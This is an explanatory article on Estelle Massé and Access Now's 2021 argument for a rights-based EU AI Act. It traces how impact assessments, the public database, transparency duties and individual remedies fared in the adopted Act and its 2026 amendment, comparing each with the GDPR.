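# Estelle Massé on fundamental-rights safeguards in the EU AI Act

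## Massé's case for an AI law based on rights

Estelle Massé is a data-protection specialist who worked at Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, while the European Union was drafting the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It takes a risk-based approach, in which the more risk lawmakers judge a system to pose, the heavier the duties on the companies that build and use it. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021) objected to that approach two months before the European Commission published its proposal. The paper called for a rights-based law that starts from the rights people hold whatever the level of risk and imposes duties to protect them. Its model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since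 2018.

### Career and authorship

Massé holds a master's degree in European law from the University of Granada. Her thesis examined how the EU and its member states share powers over protecting fundamental rights, according to re:publica's speaker profile *Estelle Masse*. She was a senior policy analyst and later Europe legislative manager at Access Now, where she led data-protection work worldwide. Access Now's *Estelle Massé (Archived Bio)* also lists her as a member of the Multistakeholder Expert Group, which helps the Commission apply the GDPR.

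She has since moved to the Commission. CPDP's conference profile *Estelle Massé* lists her as a policy officer in the international affairs and data flows unit of the justice department, focusing on Latin America and Africa. Neither profile dates the move, but the last entry on the archived Access Now page is from 4 July 2023, so she probably left after that.

Few texts on the AI Act carry Massé's name. One is the 2021 essay, in the version that the network European Digital Rights republished that March. It credits Fanny Hidvegi (then Access Now's Europe policy manager), Daniel Leufer (a policy analyst there) and Massé without specifying who wrote what, so the argument belongs to all three. A remark on enforcement from April 2021 is Massé's alone. Her profile page also lists Access Now's submission of 5 August 2021 to the Commission's consultation on the draft Act, but that document names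 only Leufer, as contact. The listing is weak evidence that she wrote it, since the same page lists guides to finding Access Now's staff at conferences. IAPP's *Estelle Massé* lists her as a speaker at a 2022 congress session titled "The AI Act: The State of The Art". None of these texts gives her opinion of the law as adopted.

### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission divides AI systems into four levels of risk. Its overview page, *AI Act*, puts nine prohibited practices at the top, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next, and most of the Act's duties apply to them. Some are high-risk because of uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or rating borrowers. Others are high-risk because they form part of products that EU safety law already covers, which Annex I lists. A third group has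 only transparency duties. For instance, the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial. The Act barely regulates the remaining systems. Kaminski (2026) notes that the rules on general-purpose AI, which lawmakers drafted later, depart from this scheme.

The Commission announced the risk-based approach in a 2020 White Paper and proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament agreed a negotiating position in 2023 that lengthened the list of bans, and adopted the final law on 13 March 2024 (Lin, 2024, *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025.

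In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The whole Act was to have applied by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. As of December 2026, the high-risk rules, which are the part of the Act that the 2021 essay bears on most directly, do not yet apply.

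### The essay's argument

Access Now published the essay on 17 February 2021, so it criticises the White Paper rather than the later draft. Under that paper's test, a system would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector, such as health, and its use involved significant risk. Hiring tools and remote biometric identification (using people's faces or bodies to recognise them at a distance) could count as high-risk in any sector.

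The authors accept risk assessment as a way for a company to estimate its operational risks, the things that could go wrong for the business, and decide which are worth reducing. They object that the Commission would have companies weigh those risks against other people's fundamental rights, which, they write, "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests".

Taken literally, that is too strong. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits proportionate limits on rights and itself recognises a freedom to conduct a business. The GDPR, the authors' own model, also contains a balancing test. Under Article 6(1)(f), a company may process personal data for its "legitimate interests" unless the person's interests or rights override them, and the company makes that judgement first. Leufer later made a narrower claim in *The EU AI Act Part 1*, an early 2024 episode of the podcast The Good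 Robot. He accepted that the law sometimes has to balance one right against another, such as freedom of expression, but denied that innovation should be weighed against rights. This is easier to defend, though still hard to reconcile with Article 6(1)(f).

The second step in the argument is that a company assessing its own product gains by understating the risk, because a lower risk class means fewer duties. This was a prediction in 2021. Leufer (2025), in *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission's Omnibus*, thinks the negotiations bore it out, and cites Article 6(3) as evidence. The original proposal classed any AI system with a purpose listed in Annex III as high-risk. During the negotiations, lawmakers allowed a provider to avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that its listed system poses no significant risk. Leufer reports that Parliament's own Legal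 Service criticised the change for making classification subjective. The main safeguard against abuse was a required entry in a public database. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in 2025, but Parliament and the member states kept it in the final amendment, while removing two of the items a provider must fill in.

Article 6(3) is narrower than Leufer's account suggests, since a listed system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Because the high-risk rules do not yet apply, nobody can know how often providers will misuse the exemption. But lawmakers did let providers, who have an interest in the outcome, judge first whether the exemption applies, as the essay had warned.

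Even an honest assessor can put a system in the wrong risk class, and the essay's third step is about the consequences. Its example is automated gender recognition, software trained to infer a person's gender from the face or other features. Hidvegi and colleagues observe that such systems are widespread and that most people think them trivial, yet they systematically misgender trans and gender non-conforming people. An advertising screen that guesses the sex of passers-by would probably not have counted as high-risk under the White Paper's test, since retail is not an obvious high-risk sector. It would then have escaped scrutiny altogether, leaving little chance of anyone discovering the mistake.

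Massé and her co-authors wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to develop or deploy an AI system, in any sector, must first show through a human rights impact assessment that it violates no rights. They do not discuss what it would cost to assess a spam filter, and the European Commission's view that most AI systems pose little or no risk is a partial answer to their proposal. But a closed list of high-risk uses also has a drawback, because although the Commission can add uses to Annex III, it will usually do so after someone has noticed the harm.

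The authors' last and most far-reaching argument is that even a high-risk label is wrong for some uses, because it implies that safeguards could make the risk tolerable. These uses include remote biometric identification, gender "detection" and other forms of behavioural prediction, which they call "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights. A more accurate gender classifier would still assign people an identity without asking them. Access Now and 61 other organisations called for outright bans, most urgently on biometric mass surveillance.

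This is a good argument for bans, but it does not show that a risk-based law cannot contain them. The Act does, under the label "unacceptable risk". Caterina Rodelli, a colleague of Leufer's, told The Good Robot that the first draft had only four bans and that Parliament pressed for many more despite resistance from national governments. The label still affects how lawmakers draft bans. The newest, for example, has prohibited AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images since 2 December 2026. If a provider did not intend that use, the ban applies only when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. For those systems, the ban works as a duty to mitigate, an approach the essay opposed for its red lines.

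### Is the GDPR a risk-based law?

Much of the essay rests on a contrast with the GDPR, which, the authors write, "is not fundamentally a risk-based law". Their main authority is the Article 29 Working Party's *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection* (2014). The Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued the statement while the GDPR was still under negotiation. It complained that people were wrongly presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to data protection rights, and insisted that companies must respect those rights "regardless of the level of the risks".

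The quotations are accurate but selective. The Article 29 Working Party opened the same statement by declaring that it had "always supported" a risk-based approach in data protection law. Its position had two parts. A person's rights, and the basic principles of processing, stay the same at every level of risk. The measures by which an organisation complies can and should vary. The GDPR as adopted in 2016 follows that division closely. (A "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process the data.)

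| GDPR provision | Content | Role of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Principles such as purpose limitation and data minimisation | Apply at every level of risk |
| Articles 12–22 | Rights to information, access, correction, erasure and objection, among others | Apply at every level of risk |
| Articles 24, 25 and 32 | Compliance measures, data protection by design, security | Scale with the likelihood and severity of the risk |
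| Article 33 | Controller reports a data breach to the authority | No duty if a risk to people is unlikely |
| Article 34 | Controller tells the people concerned about a breach | Only if the risk to them is likely to be high |
| Article 35 | Data protection impact assessment | Only if the processing is likely to pose a high risk |
| Article 36 | Controller consults the authority before it starts | Only if a high risk would remain without further measures |

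The essay also claims that risk matters in only a few articles, which understates what the bottom half of this table shows. Article 24 governs how a controller meets all its other obligations, and the Working Party said the risk-based approach had become a core element of accountability in the draft. Ireland's Data Protection Commission titles its guidance to organisations *Risk based approach*. In *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, Palumbo (2025) traces the EU's turn to risk-based digital regulation back to the GDPR negotiations.

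The word "fundamentally" makes the claim defensible, because the two laws treat low risk differently. Under the GDPR, risk mostly determines how much work a controller must do to honour a right, while under the AI Act it largely determines whether there is a safeguard at all. Someone on a small shop's mailing list can demand a copy of their data under the GDPR, however harmless the list. The AI Act gives practically nothing to someone assessed by a minimal-risk AI system, who has to look to other laws, including the GDPR.

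### The argument after 2021

Leufer and Hidvegi continued the argument without Massé in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (2024). They argue that departing from the GDPR's approach weakens the AI Act's protection of human rights, and they expect other countries to copy the risk-based model. By November 2025 Leufer was also worried that the risk-based approach might spread back into the GDPR, which he admits the 2021 authors did not foresee. Alongside its AI amendment, the Commission had proposed to limit people's right of access to their data and to give controllers more discretion over which requests to honour. Leufer adds that the French and German governments had just called for a more risk-based GDPR. Access is one of the rights that the Working Party had said must not vary with risk. If it comes to depend on a controller's discretion, the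 GDPR will lose part of the rights-based approach that made it the essay's model for an AI law.

Mei and Sag (2025), two scholars at Emory University in the United States, raise a more basic challenge in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*. They argue that EU rules on AI, including the GDPR, have never been driven mainly by rights. In their account, the EU regulates to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable, and uses the language of rights as a tool. They support this with a history of European power-balancing since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and comparisons of EU and US law in five fields, including data privacy and misinformation.

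Mei and Sag's argument supports the essay's diagnosis of the AI Act but conflicts with its view of the GDPR. If they are right, Massé and her co-authors were proposing one risk-management law as a model for fixing another. But the claims are partly about different things. Mei and Sag mostly address why the EU makes its laws, and the historical part of their case is loose because the connection between Westphalia and a right of access is distant. The essay is about what a law lets people do, and a person can enforce a right of access whether lawmakers cared about dignity or political stability.

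Other scholars doubt that the contrast is so sharp. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, sees fundamental rights as central to the Act's risk-based framework, while Vargas and De Gregorio find that European risk regulation now draws less on scientific evidence and more on constitutional values. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, instead finds the Act not risk-based enough. He criticizes, among other defects, its closed risk categories and the lack of any analysis that weighs risks against benefits. Adding such an analysis would involve more of the weighing that the 2021 essay objects to.

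Gauci (2025), a lawyer who accepts Mei and Sag's thesis, tests it against the text of the AI Act in *The European Union's AI Settlement*. He finds mostly product-safety law, under which providers manage risks, document what they did and justify any "residual risk", while authorities check the files. Outside the bans, he sees no body with the power to stop a deployment on fundamental-rights grounds alone. By contrast, he finds that Article 36 of the GDPR requires a controller whose plans still carry a high risk after mitigation to consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can object. Article 36 is one of the GDPR's risk-based provisions, yet it gives people a protection that Mei and Sag's division between rights and risk does not account for.

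## Impact assessments and public information about AI systems

Access Now called for compulsory impact assessments twice in 2021. In a February essay that Massé co-wrote, it asked for one for every AI system. In its August submission on the draft Act, which does not name her, it asked for one only for high-risk systems and accepted an assessment under the GDPR in most cases. Lawmakers adopted a requirement that differed from both proposals and tied it to a public database that covers only some users of AI.

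### Two versions of the demand

The February essay, published by Access Now, proposes that independent experts and regulators carry out the human rights impact assessment (HRIA) before anyone uses a system and repeat it regularly afterwards. The requirement would apply to both companies and public bodies. Risk assessment would come only later, to help decide how to act on the findings. The essay places the burden of proof on the developer or deployer but assigns the assessment to outsiders, and it does not explain who would appoint or pay them.

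Access Now (2021) responded in August to the Commission's draft, which put most duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and sell them under their own name. The draft required much less of "users", the organisations that the final Act calls deployers. They had to follow the instructions, use relevant input data, keep logs and report serious problems, but they had to assess a system's effects only where data protection law already required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Access Now wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a DPIA or, where the law did not require one, a human rights impact assessment (HRIA).

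Its reason was that a system's effect on rights depends on where and why someone uses it, and a provider cannot foresee every context. Lawrence-Archer (2023), in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion from the law firm AWO, gives the example of software that predicts how well a person solves problems, which could set a player's starting level in an online game or sort applicants for jobs in public administration. Only the deployer knows how an error would affect someone, even if the provider knows the software's error rate.

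Access Now's August demand was modest in practice. The submission cited a joint opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies held that a high-risk label under the AI Act creates a presumption of high risk under the GDPR if the system processes personal data. On that reading, as Access Now acknowledged, the HRIA would apply only to high-risk systems that process no personal data. Most systems listed in Annex III help make decisions about individuals, so few deployers would have had to carry one out. The submission also dropped the independent experts, and for most deployers it added only a duty to publish.

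### The dispute over duplication

Parliament's draft Article 29a, from June 2023, went further by requiring a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from deployers of all the high-risk systems in Annex III except those in critical infrastructure. The deployer had to verify that its use complied with fundamental-rights law, identify risks to marginalised people and plan in detail how to mitigate the harm. If it could not produce such a plan, it was not allowed to use the system. Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms also had to involve representatives of the people affected and give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond.

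The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, objected that this burden could deter companies from using AI in Europe. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) reports that the Council offered three alternatives, one of them little more than an online form. All three limited the duty to public authorities, with the Council arguing that private companies would face similar obligations under the planned Due Diligence Directive. The directive was a poor substitute because, as adopted in 2024, it covers only large companies.

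Opponents also argued that a FRIA would duplicate the DPIA. Lawrence-Archer replied in August 2023 that the two overlap but the DPIA leaves gaps. An organisation needs no DPIA if it processes no personal data, even if its system affects people badly. His examples include a police force that uses anonymised crime statistics to decide where to send patrols, and so sends more to neighbourhoods it already over-polices. He also doubted that every high-risk AI system meets the GDPR's threshold for requiring a DPIA. Software that schedules job interviews might count as high-risk because it is for recruitment, yet setting appointment times hardly endangers anyone's rights.

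Lawrence-Archer's third point is that, in practice, DPIAs may neglect rights other than privacy. The GDPR refers broadly to risks to "rights and freedoms", but the French, Dutch and Irish guidance he quotes focuses on privacy breaches and improper disclosure. The Irish authority's list of risks does not include discrimination by a biased algorithm. He concedes that he cannot prove this neglect, because organisations rarely publish their DPIAs.

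The opinion is right that the DPIA has gaps, but Parliament's clause would not have closed all of them. Two of the opinion's four examples without personal data, a navigation app that sends traffic through quiet streets and a railway's surge pricing, do not appear in Annex III, so neither would have needed a FRIA. The clearest advantage of a separate assessment was that Parliament's draft required deployers themselves to stop if they could not reduce a serious risk, whereas Article 36 of the GDPR leaves it to the data protection authority to intervene. The negotiators removed that duty from the final text.

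### What Article 27 requires

The European Commission's *Article 27*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the clause as lawmakers adopted it in 2024. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a system listed in Annex III, though critical infrastructure remains exempt. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, must also carry out a FRIA.

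The assessment must set out:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which categories of people the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

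The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the Act. It may be exempt from this step if the authority has allowed the use of an unchecked system for exceptional reasons such as public security. The deployer must update the assessment if it thinks any of these elements has changed. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. Relying on the provider's assessment is hard to reconcile with Access Now's reason for wanting deployers to carry out the assessment themselves.

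| | HRIA (February 2021 essay) | DPIA (GDPR) | FRIA (Parliament's draft) | FRIA (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Anyone developing or deploying AI | Organisations whose processing of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | Deployers of Annex III systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scorers, life and health insurers |
| Outside involvement | Independent experts and regulators carry it out | Views of the people concerned "where appropriate" | Compulsory consultation, except for smaller firms | Optional |
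| If serious risk remains | Developer or deployer has not met its burden of proof | Organisation consults the authority first | Deployer must not use the system | No express rule |
| Publication | Not specified | No duty | Summary, from public authorities and the largest platforms | Summary, from public authorities only, with exceptions |

Suppose a welfare office wants software to help decide who qualifies for a benefit. The office is a public body and Annex III lists this use, so it needs a fundamental rights impact assessment. It would have to record, for instance, that the software will score every new claim, that people with irregular incomes are among those affected, that the software may wrongly reject them, which caseworkers will check its results, and how a claimant can complain. It would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment as well.

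A private bank that scores loan applicants provides no public service, but it must also do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) because Article 27 of the AI Act specifically covers credit scoring.

A private firm that uses AI to screen applicants for its own warehouse jobs does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it belongs to none of the groups in Article 27. This is so even though recruitment software is high-risk under Annex III and a rejected applicant may lose as much as a rejected borrower. A city council that bought the same software would have to assess it. The firm must still carry out a DPIA if its screening meets the GDPR's threshold, as systematic scoring of applicants normally would. A DPIA would have been enough to meet the assessment demands in the August 2021 submission, but not those in the February essay.

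A coalition that included Access Now reviewed the final text in April 2024 in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Leufer and Rodelli contributed for Access Now, but Massé is not among the named contributors. The coalition takes credit for persuading lawmakers to include fundamental rights impact assessments but doubts that they will prevent violations. It objects that a deployer must list risks without judging whether they are acceptable under fundamental-rights law, and need only plan for what to do once harm occurs. This is slightly overstated, because the assessment must also describe human oversight, which can prevent harm. But Article 27 does not require a deployer to abandon a system whose risks it cannot control. The coalition also regrets that negotiators removed compulsory consultation at a late stage. Recital 96 says only that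 deployers "could" involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society.

### Prospects for the assessments

Nobody has yet had to carry out a FRIA under the Act, because the duty starts in December 2027. Judgements about whether FRIAs can work therefore rest on the design of the law. The most serious doubt comes from Gauci's 2025 finding that, outside the bans, no authority can stop a deployment on fundamental-rights grounds alone. The penalties are also weak. Article 99(4), which sets EU-wide maximum fines, covers deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA duty under Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA depends on national law.

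Fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) will also depend heavily on the questionnaire that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must develop, since deployers submit the completed form to the authority as their notification. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, welcomed FRIAs but asked the Commission to consult the public on the questionnaire and publish guidance. A welfare office that only has to name the affected groups will produce a different assessment from one that has to explain how it identified them. The AI Office had not published the questionnaire by February 2026. According to the software vendor Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, the office was still developing it after lawmakers approved the Digital Omnibus that summer. Meanwhile, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights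 have published a guide that includes their own questionnaire.

The 2026 amendment changed how a DPIA counts towards a FRIA. The original Article 27 said that where a DPIA already met one of the obligations, the FRIA would "complement" it. The version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, and requires the official questionnaire to allow for this. The FRIA must still cover all six required elements. The change saves work and largely answers the complaint about duplication, but if DPIAs concentrate on data security, as Lawrence-Archer suspects, copying will carry that emphasis into the FRIA.

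The content of DPIAs therefore matters more than before. The European Data Protection Board published a draft DPIA template on 14 April 2026 and invited comments until 9 June (A&O Shearman, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, 2026). If the final version includes clear questions about discrimination and access to services, it could improve many FRIAs too.

The Act's transitional rules are a less visible limit. Its high-risk duties will not apply to systems already on the market when those duties start, unless their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 without having to carry out a FRIA, provided that the vendor had sold the first copy before December 2027 and left the design unchanged. For systems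 intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so the welfare office would eventually have to comply.

### The EU database

Access Now welcomed the database of high-risk systems in the Commission's draft but thought it should show where they were used. A student needs to know which universities use admissions software, not just that a company sells it in the EU. In August 2021, Access Now therefore asked for the database to show every use of a listed system and to contain the deployers' impact assessments.

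Public authorities would have had to publish their impact assessments in full, because people cannot choose another provider when they deal with the state. Companies could have redacted theirs, but anyone could have asked for the full version, which would have made the redaction nearly pointless. Access Now had gone further on the public sector in April 2021, when it called in *EU takes minimal steps to regulate harmful AI systems* for the database to include all AI that public bodies use, whatever the level of risk.

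The adopted Act meets part of this demand. Article 49 requires providers to register their Annex III systems in an EU database, and public authorities to register their use of such systems. Article 71 makes most of the database public in an easily searchable, machine-readable form. A public authority must enter summaries of its FRIA and, if it has done one, its DPIA. Article 26 bars it from using a system that the provider has not registered. The welfare office in the example would therefore appear in the database with a short account of the risks it found.

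Private deployers do not have to register unless they act on a public authority's behalf. The bank must assess its credit-scoring system and notify the market surveillance authority, but the public sees neither the assessment nor a summary. The warehouse firm publishes nothing either. A researcher could find the recruitment software in the database under its provider's name, but would not learn which employers use it. This omission, which the coalition review by Amnesty International and others calls "another critical issue", leaves a large part of the 2021 demand unmet.

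Police and migration, asylum and border control authorities register in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. They enter less information and include no summary of a FRIA or DPIA. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a suspect could exploit details of how an investigative tool works, but it is harder to justify hiding from the public that a border agency uses a certain type of system at all. The coalition objects that the exception applies where the risks to rights are arguably most severe.

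In 2026, the European Parliament and Council shortened the entry for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3), but did not amend Articles 49 and 71. The provider no longer has to summarise its grounds for the exemption or list the countries where it has sold the system. The entry will still name the legal condition the provider relies on, such as that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Journalists and the people affected will find it harder to spot a wrongly exempted system because only national authorities can ask for the full reasoning.

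The timing of the registration duty is also odd. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in the fifth section of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and the postponement covers only the first three. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the first section, so there is probably little to register before December 2027.

### Telling people about AI

People have to search the database themselves, but other rules require deployers to inform them directly. Under Article 26, a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about individuals, or to help make them, must tell those individuals that it is using the system. The welfare office, the bank and the warehouse firm will all have this duty once the high-risk rules apply. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must also inform its workers and their representatives. The notice does not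 have to explain a particular decision, but the Act provides a separate right to an explanation.

Article 50 adds duties that apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who uses AI to recognise emotions must inform the people exposed to it. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt. The emotion-recognition duty has applied since August 2026.

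Access Now had argued in 2021 that notice suits some of these cases better than others. A chatbot may mislead people into thinking they are talking to a person, and a notice corrects that mistake, even if it does not remove every danger. Emotion recognition harms people mainly in ways that do not depend on whether they know about it. If police stop someone at a protest because software has labelled their face aggressive, a sign at the entrance does not help. The submission also cites research in which such systems attributed more negative emotions to Black people, which a notice would not prevent.

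Knowing about an AI system is sometimes part of the harm. Access Now gives the example of an office where Canon installed cameras that let only smiling workers into certain rooms. The workers had to know about the cameras to smile at them. More generally, people who believe a system is reading their emotions may feel pressure to perform for it.

The argument shows that notice is not enough, but notice still has some value. People who don't know that a shop analyses their faces can't avoid the shop or complain about it. Lawmakers partly accepted that notice is not enough. They banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classed other uses as high-risk. The 2021 draft had put only uses by police and migration authorities on the high-risk list. An ordinary shop that uses emotion recognition on customers must tell them, and from December 2027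 it must also follow the other rules for deployers of high-risk systems. It will not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment or register its use in the database.

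## Explanations, complaints and redress for affected people

A notice that a bank or employer uses AI is of limited use to people who cannot find out why it turned them down or complain about the decision. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act gave them no right to do either. It set out duties for companies and powers for authorities but hardly mentioned the people AI systems assess. The EU's data protection authorities called this a "blind spot" in their joint opinion on the draft.

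### From two requests to a list of rights

In August, Access Now quoted that phrase in its *submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). It asked lawmakers to add an explicit right to a reasoned decision and a way for individuals to complain.

The request for reasons came from Melanie Fink, a legal scholar who had written about the draft Act and access to justice. Her argument, as Access Now reports it, is mainly about public authorities. The state can do more harm to people's rights than most others can, so the law holds it to stricter standards of transparency and oversight. AI can undermine those standards. For example, an official who does not know why software flagged a benefit claim can hardly explain the decision to the claimant. Fink wanted the Act to confirm that the right to a reasoned decision covers decisions made with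 AI, and to clarify what counts as a sufficient explanation.

This works well for a welfare office but less well for a private employer. De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, trace the duty to give reasons to the right to good administration, which binds public bodies. Reasons let people judge "whether there is any point in applying to the court". A private firm usually doesn't owe a rejected applicant reasons, so covering private firms would require a new right.

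Access Now modelled its proposal for complaints on the ability to complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor "under Article 57 of the GDPR". That reference is wrong, because Article 57 lists the tasks of the national data protection authorities, including handling complaints, while the individual's right to complain is in Article 77. The Supervisor works under a separate regulation, and Article 57 of that regulation lists the Supervisor's tasks, which may explain the mistake. Article 77 is also the better model, because Article 78 lets people sue an authority that ignores their complaint.

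In November 2021 a coalition asked for much more. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* counts 115 organisations behind the statement and names Access Now among the ten that drafted it. The signatories are organisations, so its demands cannot be credited to Massé personally. They wanted:

- a right not to be subject to AI systems that break the Act or pose an unacceptable risk;
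- a right to an explanation of any decision taken with the help of an AI system that the Act covers, in a form accessible to people with disabilities;
- an effective remedy for individuals and groups whose rights under the Act someone has infringed;
- a right for public interest organisations to file complaints that would oblige the authority to investigate.

The last demand matters because few people complain on their own. De Gregorio and Demková note that individuals rarely use their GDPR rights, and that civil society organisations started most of the leading cases.

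Parliament adopted a good part of this list in June 2023. Its text let individuals and groups complain to a national supervisory authority, which had to tell them about the progress and outcome. They could challenge a binding decision that concerned them in court. They could also go to court if the authority did not handle the complaint or gave them no news for three months. This remedy was against the authority, not the company using the AI. Parliament also proposed a right to an explanation for all high-risk systems, covering the main parameters of the decision and the input data. It did not include a general right to be free of non-compliant systems.

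### The rights in the adopted Act

The final Act's short section on remedies contains a right to complain and a right to an explanation. A separate article allows collective actions. The table lists them alongside the GDPR's remedies.

| Right | Who can use it | Against whom | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (AI Act, Article 85) | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement | Anyone the Act binds, through the market surveillance authority | The authority takes the complaint into account |
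| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | A person significantly affected by certain AI-based decisions | The deployer | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Collective action (AI Act, Article 110) | Consumer bodies and other organisations that a member state has approved | Traders | A court order to stop, and redress where other law provides for it |
| Complaint (GDPR, Articles 77 and 78) | A person whose data someone processes | The controller or processor, through the data protection authority | News of the outcome, and court review of the authority's decision or silence |
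| Lawsuit (GDPR, Article 79) | A person whose GDPR rights someone has infringed | The controller or processor | A court order enforcing those rights |
| Compensation (GDPR, Article 82) | Anyone an infringement has harmed | The controller or processor | Money for financial or non-material damage |

Picart-Cartron (2026), in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, observes that Article 85 mirrors the wording of Article 77 of the GDPR. The two articles open similarly, but Article 85 gives complainants far less. Authorities take complaints into account "for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities", according to the text reproduced in *Article 85* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A complaint therefore helps the authority decide what to inspect, but the Act itself does not entitle the complainant to an answer. The negotiators also dropped Parliament's proposed right for complainants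 to sue an authority that does not respond. National law may provide these rights in some countries.

The 2026 amendment did not change this, although it gave the AI Office sole supervision of some systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Office has four months to tell national authorities whether it will act on their requests, but it has no such deadline for answering members of the public.

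Article 85 of the AI Act places fewer limits on who can complain than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, the processing must relate to the complainant, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the AI Act requires no specific interest. Access Now could file a complaint in its own name, as the coalition wanted, but could not force an investigation.

The right to an explanation has more conditions. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand one if:

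- the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.

The last condition favours the affected person because their own view of the harm counts. The first leaves out high-risk products under Annex I, so a patient cannot use Article 86 to ask a hospital about a diagnosis from an AI medical device that is high-risk only on that ground. The Act's recitals also refer to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, and a deployer could argue that its staff gave other factors more weight. The right can be restricted further by EU or national law, and applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

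Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not require the deployer to reconsider its decision. The Act's list of EU-wide maximum fines does not cover breaches of this article or of the rules on fundamental rights impact assessments, so the penalties are mostly left to national law. The 2026 amendment makes an exception for systems that the AI Office supervises, because the Office can fine companies for breaking any applicable provision. The exception covers a deployer only if it belongs to the same undertaking as the provider.

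BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. It also takes credit for getting Article 86 into the Act, so Access Now was not alone in pressing for it. De Gregorio and Demková find Article 86's wording about as ambiguous as the GDPR's, and think it leaves open how to identify the AI system's influence on a decision.

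The European Commission's *Article 110* adds the AI Act to the list of laws that organisations can enforce under the EU's directive on representative actions. The directive's full title, given in a footnote to SpringLex's *Article 110 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, limits it to "the collective interests of consumers". An approved consumer organisation could sue a bank on behalf of borrowers the bank had scored with a non-compliant system. People claiming benefits from a welfare office are probably outside the directive, because they are not dealing with a trader. Article 110 gives organisations a procedure for claiming what other laws already allow, but creates no new right to damages, even for borrowers.

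### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR has had its own rules on automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made these provisions much more useful.

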